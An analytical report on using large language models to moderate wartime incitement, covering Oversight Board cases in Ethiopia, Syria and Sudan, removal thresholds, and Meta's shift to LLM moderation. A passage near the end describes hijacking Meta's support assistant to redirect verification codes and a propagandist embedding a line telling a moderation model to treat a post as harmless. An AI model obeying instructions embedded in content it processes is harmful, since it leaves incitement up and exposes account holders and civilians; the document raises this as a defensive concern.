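Here is an invented post by a café owner with 900 followers: "We have been patient with the people across the river. On Saturday we all walk to the bridge together."

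| Factor | Quiet town | Town with a militia at its edge | Where a model could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A dispute over fishing rights, no violence for years | The militia arrived on Tuesday, and two houses across the river burned on Wednesday | Notes that someone wrote this week |
| Speaker | Chairs the anglers' club | Chairs the anglers' club, and his cousin commands the militia | Account data, which omits the cousin |
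| Intent | Almost certainly a protest | A protest, or an attack that looks like one | A guess |
| Content and form | No slur and no threat | The same | The post |
| Extent | 900 followers | 900 followers, some of them armed | The platform's count, without the weapons |
| Likelihood of harm | Very low | Considerable, and by Saturday | An estimate from everything above |

Suppose that people who knew both towns would put the chance that the same post is incitement at 0.1% in the quiet town and 30% in the town with a militia. If 990 of every 1,000 posts like this come from quiet towns and ten from towns with a militia, about four of the 1,000 are incitement. A model given only the text should therefore score all of them at 0.4%. That score is correct on average but far too low for the posts from towns with a militia, where people may die.

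### When to remove a post

A company that has a probability still needs to decide what to do with it. Call the probability that a post is incitement p, the cost of wrongly removing a lawful post C_wrong, and the cost of leaving incitement up C_miss. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when

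p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If missing a case of incitement is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a lawful post, the threshold for removal is a probability of incitement of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. At that threshold, a model with good background notes would remove the ten posts from towns with a militia, of which about three would be incitement and about seven lawful. The model given only the words would remove none of them.

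The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of 100 posts that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.1, ten are incitement and 90 are lawful. Removing all 100 does as much harm as leaving them up, since 90 wrongful removals are as harmful as ten misses. But if only 1% of the posts scored at 0.1 are incitement, the company deletes 99 lawful posts for each one it catches, doing 99 units of harm to prevent nine. Removal would make sense at that rate only if a miss were more than 99 times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

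Miscalibrated scores are easy to find. If a Tigrinya speaker reads a random hundred posts that a model scored as 10 percent likely to be incitement, about ten should be incitement. Finding only one or two would show that the scores are too high. Keeping scores accurate during a war is harder, because the share of posts that are incitement can change within days.

The company can also slow a post's spread instead of deleting it. Suppose slowing does a fifth as much harm as deletion when the post is lawful, and prevents half the harm when it is incitement. If missing incitement is still nine times as harmful as deleting a lawful post, the company should leave posts alone when the probability of incitement is below about 4%, slow them between 4% and 15%, and delete them only above 15%. Adding the milder measure protects more people and deletes fewer lawful posts.

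Lawyers may dislike a threshold this low because, under OHCHR's text, limits on speech must remain exceptional. A company that removes posts at a threshold of 0.1 knowingly deletes some that are 90% likely to be lawful. That seems defensible for a few days in a town with a militia outside it, but very hard to defend as a permanent setting for a whole country.

### Similar threats, opposite rulings

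On 5 November 2021, the communications office of Tigray's regional government posted in Amharic that federal soldiers should turn their guns on the prime minister's "group" and that soldiers who refused to surrender would die. Ten users reported the post and Meta's software flagged it, but two Amharic-speaking reviewers decided that it broke no rule. Specialists whom Meta had convened the day before the post to monitor the crisis overruled them. By then the post had been up for about two days. People viewed it more than 300,000 times in total.

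The Oversight Board's *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022) applies all six Rabat factors and upholds the post's removal. The speaker was an official body with authority over Tigrayan forces and had 260,000 followers. Those forces were advancing beyond Tigray, and the government was telling civilians to take up arms. The Board thought the two days the post stayed up were a long time in those conditions.

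Three years later in Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. One of its commanders told Assad's soldiers, "You have no choice but to be killed, flee or defect." A self-described journalist posted the speech, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes. Software deleted another post, which quoted the HTS leader urging his fighters on, within minutes. HTS entered Damascus the next day.

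In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the whole Oversight Board agreed that both posts broke Meta's rules, but a majority ordered Meta to restore them. The majority reasoned that people in Syria needed to know what the rebels were about to do, and that sharing the speeches was unlikely to cause further harm. A minority thought the speeches contained orders to kill and little that would help civilians stay safe.

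The two threats to soldiers are so nearly interchangeable that a model given only the words would have no basis for treating them differently. Board members, who had the context, still disagreed with one another. Part of the difficulty is that armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who have not surrendered. The Cato Institute's *Oversight Board Comment Moderating Wartime Content* notes that the Board had asked in the Ethiopian case whether Meta should allow calls for violence that the law of war permits. In 2025 the Board was still asking Meta what it had done to bring its rules into line with that law.

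The Amharic post about Raya Kobo, which accused Tigrayan civilians of helping to commit atrocities, shows why it is hard to judge how likely a single post is to lead to harm. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, Meta's classifier gave the post a low score, and it reached a human reviewer only because Meta sends some low-scoring Amharic posts for review to improve the software. The post contained no direct call to violence, but commenters wrote that revenge was the only option. The Board argued that a single rumour may do little while many of them build up to violence, and cited the calls to genocide in Rwanda. Culliford (2022) reported that Meta took the post down as ordered but disagreed with the Board's reasoning.

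Other cases are clearer. During protests against the Ethiopian government's plan to dissolve a regional paramilitary force, one post named a general and gave a hotel's address and photograph. Meta left the post up until the Oversight Board asked about it, then agreed that it broke its rule against calls for violence.

### How well models judge incitement

Researchers have tested models on hate speech far more often than on incitement. The closest test in a South Asian language is a competition that Saha and colleagues (2023) ran to classify Bangla YouTube comments about communal violence. Teams had to separate direct threats from "passive" violence, which includes insults and justifications of violence, and from harmless comments. The best of 27 teams did respectably, with a macro F1 of 76 out of 100, but the labels describe only the words of a comment, not the speaker, the reach or what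 happened next.

Some models also struggle with the simpler task of identifying which side a message supports. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared three methods on 736 hand-labelled messages. A small fine-tuned model was right 72% of the time, and two methods that needed no labels were 8 to 11 percentage points worse. None of the three was a current LLM, which would probably do better. Part of the difficulty is that channels on both sides used the same words about death and victims, though the pro-Israel channels mostly used them in a neutral, report-like tone and the pro-Palestine channels used them much more negatively. Software that relies on vocabulary could easily confuse mourning with a threat.

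Different systems can also judge the same sentence differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than a million artificial English sentences about 125 groups. The systems differed widely in what they counted as hate speech, and more so for some groups than for others. If commercial systems disagree this much about English sentences that need no background, they will probably disagree more about messages that do, such as one about a walk to a bridge. Agreement between them would be weak evidence that they were right, since developers train them on much of the same text.

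Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an LLM can apply the Rabat factors to wartime posts, with and without background notes. The Board's rulings would make a poor test because there are few of them and current models were probably trained on them.

### Forecasting violence from posts

If online speech predicted violence, a company could lower its thresholds and call in reviewers before the violence began. Ali, Yimam and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced voices*, interviewed people about the war in northern Ethiopia and concluded that social media had made polarisation and violence worse. They hope that software that analyses posts can help with early warning, but they did not test any. They also cite a study of 157 countries from 2000 to 2019, in which wider social media use was correlated with more numerous and more severe conflicts. A company could not use that correlation to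 predict which town will be in danger next week.

Finer-grained evidence comes mostly from rich countries at peace. *Hate in the Machine* (Williams et al., 2020) found that areas of London with more anti-Black and anti-Muslim tweets also had more racially and religiously aggravated crime. This was a correlation, and London police record crimes far more completely than anyone does during a war.

Two African elections show how forecasts of violence based on online speech can fail. Umati, a Kenyan project that monitored online speech around the 2013 election, recorded many calls to violence, but the country avoided anything like the killings of 2007–08. Hateful posts by ordinary users are also a poor guide to what a government's own forces will do. In Ethiopia, Oxford researchers found very little hate speech on Facebook around the 2015 election, but security forces killed hundreds of people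 in the months after protests broke out in Oromia that November.

Forecasts, like classifiers, produce many false alarms when the events they predict are rare. If two of a country's 100 districts see an outbreak of violence each week, a system that predicts 80% of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the quiet districts would give about 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones in ten weeks. That would be accurate enough to justify asking a Tigrinya speaker to watch a district more closely, but not to justify deleting its residents' posts.

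### Meta's crisis protocol

*Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021) describes how Meta reviews countries every six months and ranks them by their risk of violence. Ethiopia was in the top tier from late 2020, but Meta told the Oversight Board in the Raya Kobo case that this ranking did not affect its classifiers' performance.

Meta announced a protocol for sudden crises in August 2022, after the Board had recommended one. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes it in a few paragraphs. Staff assess the risk of imminent harm, then choose from a set of policy and product measures. The measures Meta lists for high-risk events include limits on product features, on how fast people can send messages and on how widely posts spread. The Board wanted Meta to publish the protocol as a separate policy. Meta declined in *Violence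 in Ethiopia*, saying that the protocol only guides how staff use existing policies.

The Syrian decision shows more clearly what the protocol does. Meta designated Syria a crisis in early December 2024, then began removing calls to arms and claims that someone was linked to the Assad regime. It also helped fact-checkers find rumours. A similar rule on alleged links would have covered the posts that accused Meareg Amare of ties to the TPLF. But HTS had launched its offensive on 27 November and the regime fell on 8 December, so the measures came well into the offensive.

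Meta set up no special operations centre for Sudan after war broke out there in April 2023, because it thought its ordinary processes were enough. The Oversight Board disagreed in *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive*. Meta had meanwhile created a general crisis team and told the Board that this fulfilled the Board's request for a lasting mechanism, although it had established no such mechanism for Sudan.

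The protocol has not solved the problem. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (March 2026) found Meta's approach inefficient even with the protocol in force. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that trusted partners told the Board that Meta had become less responsive, partly because it had cut its internal teams.

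On the day staff write a crisis rule, an LLM could apply it to every post, along with background notes and a lower threshold. Meta's staff would still have to notice the war and decide that it counts as a crisis, which was the slow step in Syria and Sudan.

### What automation puts at risk

#### Evidence of war crimes

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. A fighter known as Abu Lulu had appeared in TikTok videos apparently carrying out summary executions, according to Africanews' *Sudan's RSF arrests fighters suspected of summary executions in El Fasher* (2025). The RSF later released footage of him in custody. The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher* (2026) reconstructs three days of abuses from similar visual material and identifies RSF commanders who were repeatedly present.

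Rules against graphic violence and against support for armed groups cover many such videos, so a fast and accurate model might delete them before an investigator could save a copy. Losses were already common before LLMs. Human Rights Watch (2020) checked 5,396 social media items cited in its own reports and found that 619 (11%) were no longer available, though users may have taken some of them down themselves.

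Slow removal also does harm. Videos of captives humiliate them and can endanger their families, and the Board ruled that Meta should have removed an RSF video showing an identifiable prisoner much sooner. Companies can avoid much of the tension between removing videos and preserving evidence by hiding a video at once and keeping a copy for investigators. The Board has recommended this, and NDI, a US organisation that promotes democracy, also advises platforms in its crisis plan to preserve data for accountability.

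Some footage should stay up. Meta removed a video of a civilian injured after Sudan's 2021 coup and later restored it behind a warning screen, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video* (2022). The Oversight Board (2022) asked Meta to allow such videos when people share them to document abuses. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) covered two more users who had posted videos to raise awareness and had them removed by Meta.

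#### Warnings and condemnations

The user who posted about Raya Kobo said that he wanted to protect his community. The Board accepted that true reports of atrocities can save lives, and nobody could check this one because communications were down. Wrongly deleting a warning may therefore do as much harm as leaving incitement up. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for deletion rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

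Civilians in Sudan used Facebook to find safe routes and learn where the fighting was, and some of that information came from the RSF. In Syria, Meta's rule was to remove quotations from a banned group whenever the user's purpose was unclear. People living under a dictatorship have good reason not to explain their purpose, and a model that applied this rule perfectly would remove more of their posts than human reviewers do.

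Limiting a post's reach can also keep people from seeing a witness's account. Meta restored the video from al-Shifa hospital and another from the same war but kept both out of recommendations, although it had accepted that they raised awareness. According to the press report *Meta accused of mishandling Israel* (2023), the Board criticised this too.

The best argument for using LLMs to judge incitement is that, unlike a list of banned words, they can take into account a post's caption and the surrounding comments. However, they still often mistake a sentence that condemns hatred for hatred. Before deleting a post, a company could use an LLM to ask the author whether it was meant as a report or warning rather than incitement, though supporters of an armed group would soon learn which answer to give.

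#### One mistake, many posts

A model that misreads a phrase gets every post containing it wrong, perhaps on several platforms at once, while a human reviewer's misreading affects only some posts. At the panel that Digital Watch summarised, Marlene Owizniak of the European Center for Nonprofit Law pointed out that smaller platforms such as Discord and Reddit often build on the same few models. A developer's decision about Palestinian posts, for example, affects every platform using the developer's model unless the platform retrains it.

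Human inconsistency is also unfair, and it is harder to trace than an LLM's errors. In the Raya Kobo case, Meta could not confirm which part of its hate speech rule the two moderators had applied, because moderators record only the general policy. An LLM can store a reason with every decision. A company that discovers a systematic error can quickly find and restore all the affected posts, but discovering an error in Tigrinya moderation requires someone who reads Tigrinya.

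#### Governments at war

The Rabat experts complained that states often leave real incitement unpunished while using vague incitement laws against minorities. A government in a civil war has a strong incentive to press platforms to moderate in the same way. Ethiopia's government declared the TPLF a terrorist organisation in May 2021. Meta's policies already favour states in one respect, since they allow calls for violence against groups on the company's list of dangerous organisations but forbid them against regular armies, however each side behaves. If an LLM does the moderating, an official only needs to get one instruction changed, whereas before he needed thousands of reviewers to go along.

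On the other hand, security forces can threaten a human reviewer or her family, but not a model. A model's written instructions are also easy to publish and compare between wars, which would help answer the charge that Meta bent its rules quickly for Ukraine and slowly for Ethiopia. So far Meta has preferred secrecy. It listed the RSF as a terrorist organisation in August 2023 without telling the public. Its February 2025 guidance on what Syrians could share from their new president, the former HTS leader, became public only when the Board announced its cases.

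#### False reports

Armed groups and their supporters can report an opponent's posts in bulk. The Raya Kobo user suspected that TPLF supporters had reported him, but Meta's software had picked out his post. An LLM can judge a post by its words regardless of how many people report it, but only if the company designs the system carefully. If each report triggered a fresh check with an independent 2% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless post, fifty reports would create a 64% chance of deletion (1 − 0.98^50). Reusing the first verdict for later reports would prevent this.

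Moderation may fail more often by leaving up posts that should be removed. Three Facebook users reported the video of the RSF's prisoner four times in August 2023. Meta's software gave it low scores for severity and expected reach, and the company closed the reports without human review. It also closed an appeal automatically, under a rule left over from the Covid-19 pandemic. The video stayed up until the Board asked about it in October. Even a mediocre language model would have done better if it could follow the speaker's Arabic, because he says that he belongs to the RSF and names its commander.

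## What platforms have deployed and what they disclose

Since closing the reports about the RSF's prisoner in 2023, Meta has moved much of its moderation to LLMs, faster than it first said it would. It has published encouraging results for scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual content. But it appears to have published nothing on how well the new systems detect hate speech in Amharic, Tigrinya, Burmese or any other individual language, so outsiders can't tell whether moderation in those languages has improved.

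### Fewer removals first

In January 2025, Meta set out to remove less content by mostly waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations and requiring more certainty before deleting a post. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it explained that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. That is at least a couple of hundred thousand wrongful removals a day. Staff audited the automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds on others.

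Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a cut of more than 75% by August. Part of the drop comes from removing less, since deleting half as many posts with the same precision produces half as many mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a sharp fall in Facebook's removals for hateful conduct after January, and EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* puts them at 3.4 million for the first quarter.

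Outside the United States, the improvement looks much smaller. Meta's first worldwide precision figures, published in December 2025, were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. If the earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten was also worldwide, the error rate had fallen only a little, or possibly not at all.

Meta also reported that the prevalence of most violations had barely changed, which would mean the lighter enforcement did little harm. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights organisation based in Beirut, objects that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses and reports hate speech. If a company stops counting some insults as violations, measured prevalence falls even when people's posts stay the same. SMEX is probably right that the figures from before and after January can't be compared.

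### LLMs enter the review queue

Meta first made claims about LLMs in the same report for early 2025. It said it had trained them on its rules and that they were starting to do better than people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. It also said it was using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule.

Using a language model to clear harmless posts from the review queue is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but the model's mistakes are hard to notice. If it wrongly clears a call to violence, no reviewer reads the post, and there is no removal for anyone to appeal. GPT-4o found only 32% of the hateful Tigrinya comments in Ibrahim and colleagues' test. A model that did as badly in a review queue, and was confident in its wrong answers, would clear most of the hateful posts before a Tigrinya speaker could read them.

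In December 2025 Meta described one test in which the newest LLMs were better than both its software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta expected to move to such models "over the next few years".

On 19 March 2026, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta announced systems that would cover "languages spoken by 98% of people online", compared with around 80 languages before. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back on contractors such as Accenture, which supply many of its human reviewers. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, which APC notes included people on the integrity teams that work against hate speech and disinformation.

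### How much of the work LLMs now do

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the article differ on when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it had already happened, and Social Media Today (2026) writes that AI tools manage half of these tasks "now".

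If the 2025 date is right, LLMs reached one half before Meta announced the new systems, and much of that half was probably the queue clearing Meta had described that May. If they reached it only in mid-2026, they took over a great deal of work within about three months of the announcement. Either date is possible. Social Media Today also concludes that AI will soon make virtually all decisions about posts, but the other two summaries limit the 90% target to certain types of content, and none of the three says whether those include hate speech.

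The *Financial Times* also reported that the models learn partly from past decisions by human reviewers. English has a huge and fairly reliable supply of these decisions, but those in Ethiopian languages would include decisions by moderators who told DAIR's researchers that they often judged posts in languages or dialects they did not know, so the models would learn some of those moderators' mistakes.

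Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch may matter little for English but could matter a lot for low-resource languages, where companies' models differ widely. On the Burmese benchmark, Google's best model scored far higher than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Muse Spark is newer and may be much better than Llama 4, but Meta would need to repeat any Burmese accuracy tests it ran with Gemini.

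### What 98% of people online means

Meta claimed that 98% of people online speak a language its systems cover. In their response to the announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board wrote that Meta's models would work in 98% of the languages spoken by people online, which is a much stronger claim. The world has about 7,000 languages, but half its population speaks one of some two dozen as a first language, so a company can reach nearly everybody while leaving out most languages.

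It also makes the comparison with the old figure less impressive than it sounds. Meta compared a share of people with a number of languages. Eighty well-chosen languages, counting second-language speakers, might already have covered about 90% of people online. The old figure may also have measured something else, since Meta has long used "80 languages" to describe its human reviewers.

#### One person, two languages

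Many people who speak a small language also speak a larger one. A Kenyan who writes to her neighbours in Luo and to her bank in Swahili counts toward the 98% even if the system covers only Swahili. In a hypothetical district in northern Ethiopia, 1,000 people are online and each writes one post a day. Those who speak both Tigrinya and a larger language write four-fifths of their posts in Tigrinya.

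| | People | Posts in Amharic | Posts in Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak both languages | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Speak only Tigrinya | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Speak only Amharic | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

A system that covered Amharic but not Tigrinya would reach 92% of the people in this district but only 20% of their posts. Meta did not name the languages in its announcement, but it may well cover Tigrinya, because it has had Tigrinya-speaking reviewers since at least 2021. The same problem could arise in Myanmar, where many speakers of Shan, Karen and Kachin languages also know Burmese.

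Counting languages also hides differences between dialects. The old count of 80 languages presumably already covered Sudanese users because they write Arabic, so the new figure does not imply that moderation will improve for them. Any improvement would have to come from better accuracy in Sudanese Arabic, which Meta's enforcement reports do not measure separately.

#### The other 2%

Roughly 6 billion people are online, so 2% is about 120 million, slightly less than the population of Ethiopia. About 1.1 billion of the people online live in China, where the government blocks Facebook and nearly everyone online speaks Mandarin. If Meta counted them, they raise the percentage covered without using the service, and the 120 million are closer to 2.5% of people online outside China.

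These 120 million would be people who speak no covered language. They probably live disproportionately in rural and poor areas, some of which are at war. The count also leaves out people who are offline, although others can still post calls to attack them.

#### Coverage is a low bar

In the weakest sense, a system covers a language if it returns an answer for posts in that language. GPT-4o returned answers for Oromo comments but found only 8% of the hateful ones. In *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026) have since criticised Ethiopia's AI policy for gaps in areas including fairness between languages. Meta promises accuracy benchmarks for every model before deployment. It may hold its models to a demanding standard in each language, but it has not published the benchmarks or said whether a model must pass them in every language it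 covers.

### The results Meta has published

Meta's headline result is that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The *Financial Times* published these figures in June, a spokesman repeated them to the *New York Times* in July, and in November Meta told *The Guardian* that "the latest tests" showed the same two numbers. Unless new tests produced exactly the same percentages, the latest tests were at least five months old, and it is unclear whether they used Gemini or Muse Spark.

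Both numbers are relative changes, and Meta has not published the underlying rates. If human reviewers get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would mean 8.7 wrong decisions. If they find 40 of every 100 violations, finding 10% more would mean 44 found and 56 still online.

Both are also averages. Suppose 98% of decisions concern well-resourced languages and 2% concern other languages, with the same initial error rate in both groups. If mistakes fell by 15% in the first group and rose by 85% in the second, the overall error rate would still fall by 13% (0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 1.85 = 0.87). Nobody outside Meta has evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from an average dominated by English, Spanish and Portuguese.

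Comparisons with human reviewers are also hard to interpret in a small language. Before deployment, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a reasonable test when Meta has hundreds of them, but if it has only three, the result depends heavily on what they know about the conflict. DAIR's experts initially disagreed on 71% of posts about Tigray.

#### Where the gains are

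The detailed results are about other kinds of content. The first three come from the March announcement, and the last comes from Meta's enforcement report for the first half of 2026.

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day stopped that no review team had caught |
| Adult sexual solicitation | More than twice as many violations found as human reviewers found, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
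| Impersonation of public figures | 80% fewer user reports |
| Adult nudity on Facebook | Prevalence down from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% |

These are real improvements, and the scam result in particular would be hard to achieve by adding reviewers. In these areas, however, the deciding evidence is often something other than the wording, such as an image, a logo, a web address or the age of an account. Meta says the new systems also understand regional code words and slang, but the only example in its announcement is a fake website for a sporting goods shop, which the model recognised from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious address.

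Meta publishes the prevalence of hateful conduct, the number of items it acted on, the share it found before a user reported them, and the numbers appealed and restored. It doesn't break any of these down by language. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta attributes a rise in violent and graphic content to "real world events" without saying where the violence was. It puts the prevalence of such content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21%, up by about a third in six months.

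#### Measuring with the same kind of model

Prevalence is the most useful number Meta publishes, because it includes posts the company missed. Staff estimate it by labelling a sample of what people see. In March 2026 Meta said it would begin using AI to help with the measurement.

This could make prevalence cheap to estimate in many more languages, which would be a large gain if Meta published the results, but the model's errors could bias the estimates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled Tigrinya posts are hateful, and the measuring model detects 40 of them and flags nothing else. The estimated prevalence would be 0.4% instead of the true 1%. If a similar model does the moderating, the 60 missed posts will mostly be ones that moderation also left up. False positives would raise the estimate, perhaps by much more than the missed posts lower it.

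The figures already depend on how people label the sample. Meta attributed apparent rises in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the posts, so a change of labeller can be mistaken for a change in what users see.

### What staff and users say

In November 2026 *The Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who thought the company was replacing reviewers too fast. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they said that the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. They described "skeleton teams". bdnews24 reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, whereas Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams still have half or two-thirds of their former staff.

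One employee told the paper that it had become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could help with a difficult case. This may matter most in a war, because trusted partners depend on reaching such people. The *Financial Times* had heard similar complaints in June, including that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects these complaints.

The employees are anonymous, and they had reason to think badly of the replacement because their colleagues had just lost their jobs. But they were also well placed to see errors that outsiders can't. The published accounts name no language other than English and give no error rates, so they support the general worry about low-resource languages but don't show how large the problem is in any of them.

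The article also cited a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, of 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The bdnews24 report doesn't explain how the group collected them. If the count relies on people reporting takedowns, as such counts usually do, some of the rise may come from more people having heard of the group. The count covers whole accounts, so it is a poor measure of how often individual posts are removed.

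Outsiders often cannot tell whether an LLM caused a wrongful removal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation into people who had lost their accounts. One couple ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are evidence about the older tools and the appeals process, but don't show that the new models are worse.

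In March Meta promised that people would make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. For a single deleted post, it promised only that the user could appeal. The video from al-Shifa hospital was a single deleted post, and software rejected the appeal to restore it.

LLMs can also be manipulated by instructions in the text they process, a weakness that older classifiers lack. In 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. Social Media Today puts the number of accounts at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000. Meta says it has fixed the fault. The assistant is separate from the moderation system, but a moderation model also receives text written by strangers, and a propagandist could add a line to a post telling the model to treat the post as harmless. Developers can train models to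 ignore such lines, but they would need to check that the training works in Tigrinya as well as in English.

### The Oversight Board's position

The Board's co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, less distressing work for reviewers and better moderation in low-resource languages. They warned that LLMs still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, can be biased, and may not keep pace with sudden crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

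Meta has repeated its overall averages but, judging by its enforcement reports, has not released results for any conflict zone. Splitting results by language would take little extra work, because Meta must already have compared each system with reviewers on some set of posts to decide when it was ready. Meta could publish error rates without the examples, or wait a few months, to address the fair objection that detailed results would show propagandists where moderation is weakest. Propagandists in Ethiopia seem to have found the weak spots without published results.

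The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a study the Board opened on 1 October 2026. The study will produce guidance for the whole industry, and it asks the public for evidence on low-resource languages, images, audio and video, when a model should refer a post to a person, and how to audit LLM moderation systems. The Board also has early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system, which makes it one of the few outside bodies able to see how the system works.

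Confidential access is much better than none, but the Board may not be free to publish what it learns, and Meta funds it. The Board usually reviews individual posts, which is a good way to expose a bad rule or a broken appeal but is poorly suited to estimating recall in Amharic, because people rarely appeal about posts that no one noticed.

### Wars since the rollout

The renewed fighting in Tigray is the clearest test so far of whether the new systems help, and it involves the same languages in which Facebook's moderation failed in 2020 and 2021. Clashes between federal forces and forces linked to the TPLF resumed in western Tigray on 1 or 2 August 2026, the Vatican's Fides agency reported on allAfrica. By late September, the TPLF had seized airports and attacked neighbouring regions, according to AFP's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026).

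Meta's published data won't show for some time how well its systems are working there. Meta now reports every six months, and its latest figures end in June, about a month before the fighting resumed. The next figures will presumably also be worldwide totals. Meta is also moving to AI-first enforcement in phases, and it has not said whether LLMs make the decisions about Amharic or Tigrinya hate speech yet. If dangerous posts stayed up this autumn, outsiders could not tell whether a language model had missed them, no system had scanned them, or a report was waiting for human review.

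Meta's January 2025 policy of relying on user reports may matter more than its choice of model. AFP reported a telecoms disruption in Tigray that raised fears of another blockade like the one in the last war. People who are cut off can't report posts about themselves, while people elsewhere in Ethiopia and abroad can keep writing them. A system that waits for reports would do badly in those conditions, even if its model handled Tigrinya well. Meta can scan for hate speech by default in a crisis, as it did in Libya, and doing so would probably help more than a better model.

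Tigray also shows how quickly a model's information about a conflict can go out of date. In May 2026, before Ethiopia's June election, Code for Africa found TikTok users falsely claiming that the federal government had officially withdrawn from the 2022 peace agreement. They had misread an open letter by the TPLF's chairman. By November, as Gathimba wrote, the truce had collapsed. A model still using background notes from May that treated "the peace deal is dead" as a dangerous rumour would by then have been suppressing a fair description of events.

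Warnings came early enough for the companies to prepare. In 2025 DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content* described posts encouraging war between Ethiopia and Eritrea as spreading unchecked, and called for pressure on the companies. It predates the rollout, so it is a baseline at best. The evidence from Meta's platforms after March is mostly anecdotal. Global Voices' *Ethiopian TikTok grieves a popular creator* (2026), a commentary on a woman's death after online abuse, complains that the same material stayed up on both TikTok and Meta, although each company's published rules forbid it. The case was unrelated to the war, and it is not known which system judged the material.

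### TikTok, YouTube and X

In April 2025, TikTok told AFP that it moderated with technology and people "in over 70 languages, including Amharic", and removed 92% of violating content before anyone reported it, according to The Star's *Online threats in Ethiopia reveal content moderation failures* (2025). Like Facebook's similar figures for Myanmar and Ethiopia, the 92% excludes violating content that the company missed. An Ethiopian activist who had fled the country after threats said TikTok "abysmally fails" in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo. Workineh Diribsa, a journalism professor at Jimma University, also disputed the company's claims.

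A little research supports the complaints. An opinion piece from *Addis Standard*, republished by allAfrica, cites a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, on how TikTok users evade filters by mixing English words with Ge'ez script or using coded local terms. This is consistent with GPT-4o's sharp drop in performance on code-mixed comments. The piece also alleges that TikTok often answers reports of explicit calls for violence with a stock reply that it found no violation, and that it takes a cut of the gifts viewers send to people who stir up ethnic hatred on live streams. Live video is especially hard to moderate because the harm may be done before a reviewer sees it.

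Some Ethiopian creators complain of wrongful removals. In a March 2026 article, the organisation Inform Africa alleged that rivals were using coordinated mass reports to trigger automatic removals. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, TikTok replied that it acts on violations, whatever the number of reports, and that the article offered only a few anecdotal opinions. TikTok could strengthen its answer by publishing how often it reverses removals of Amharic videos that drew many reports.

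The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, to report how many human moderators they have and how accurate their automated systems are for each official EU language.

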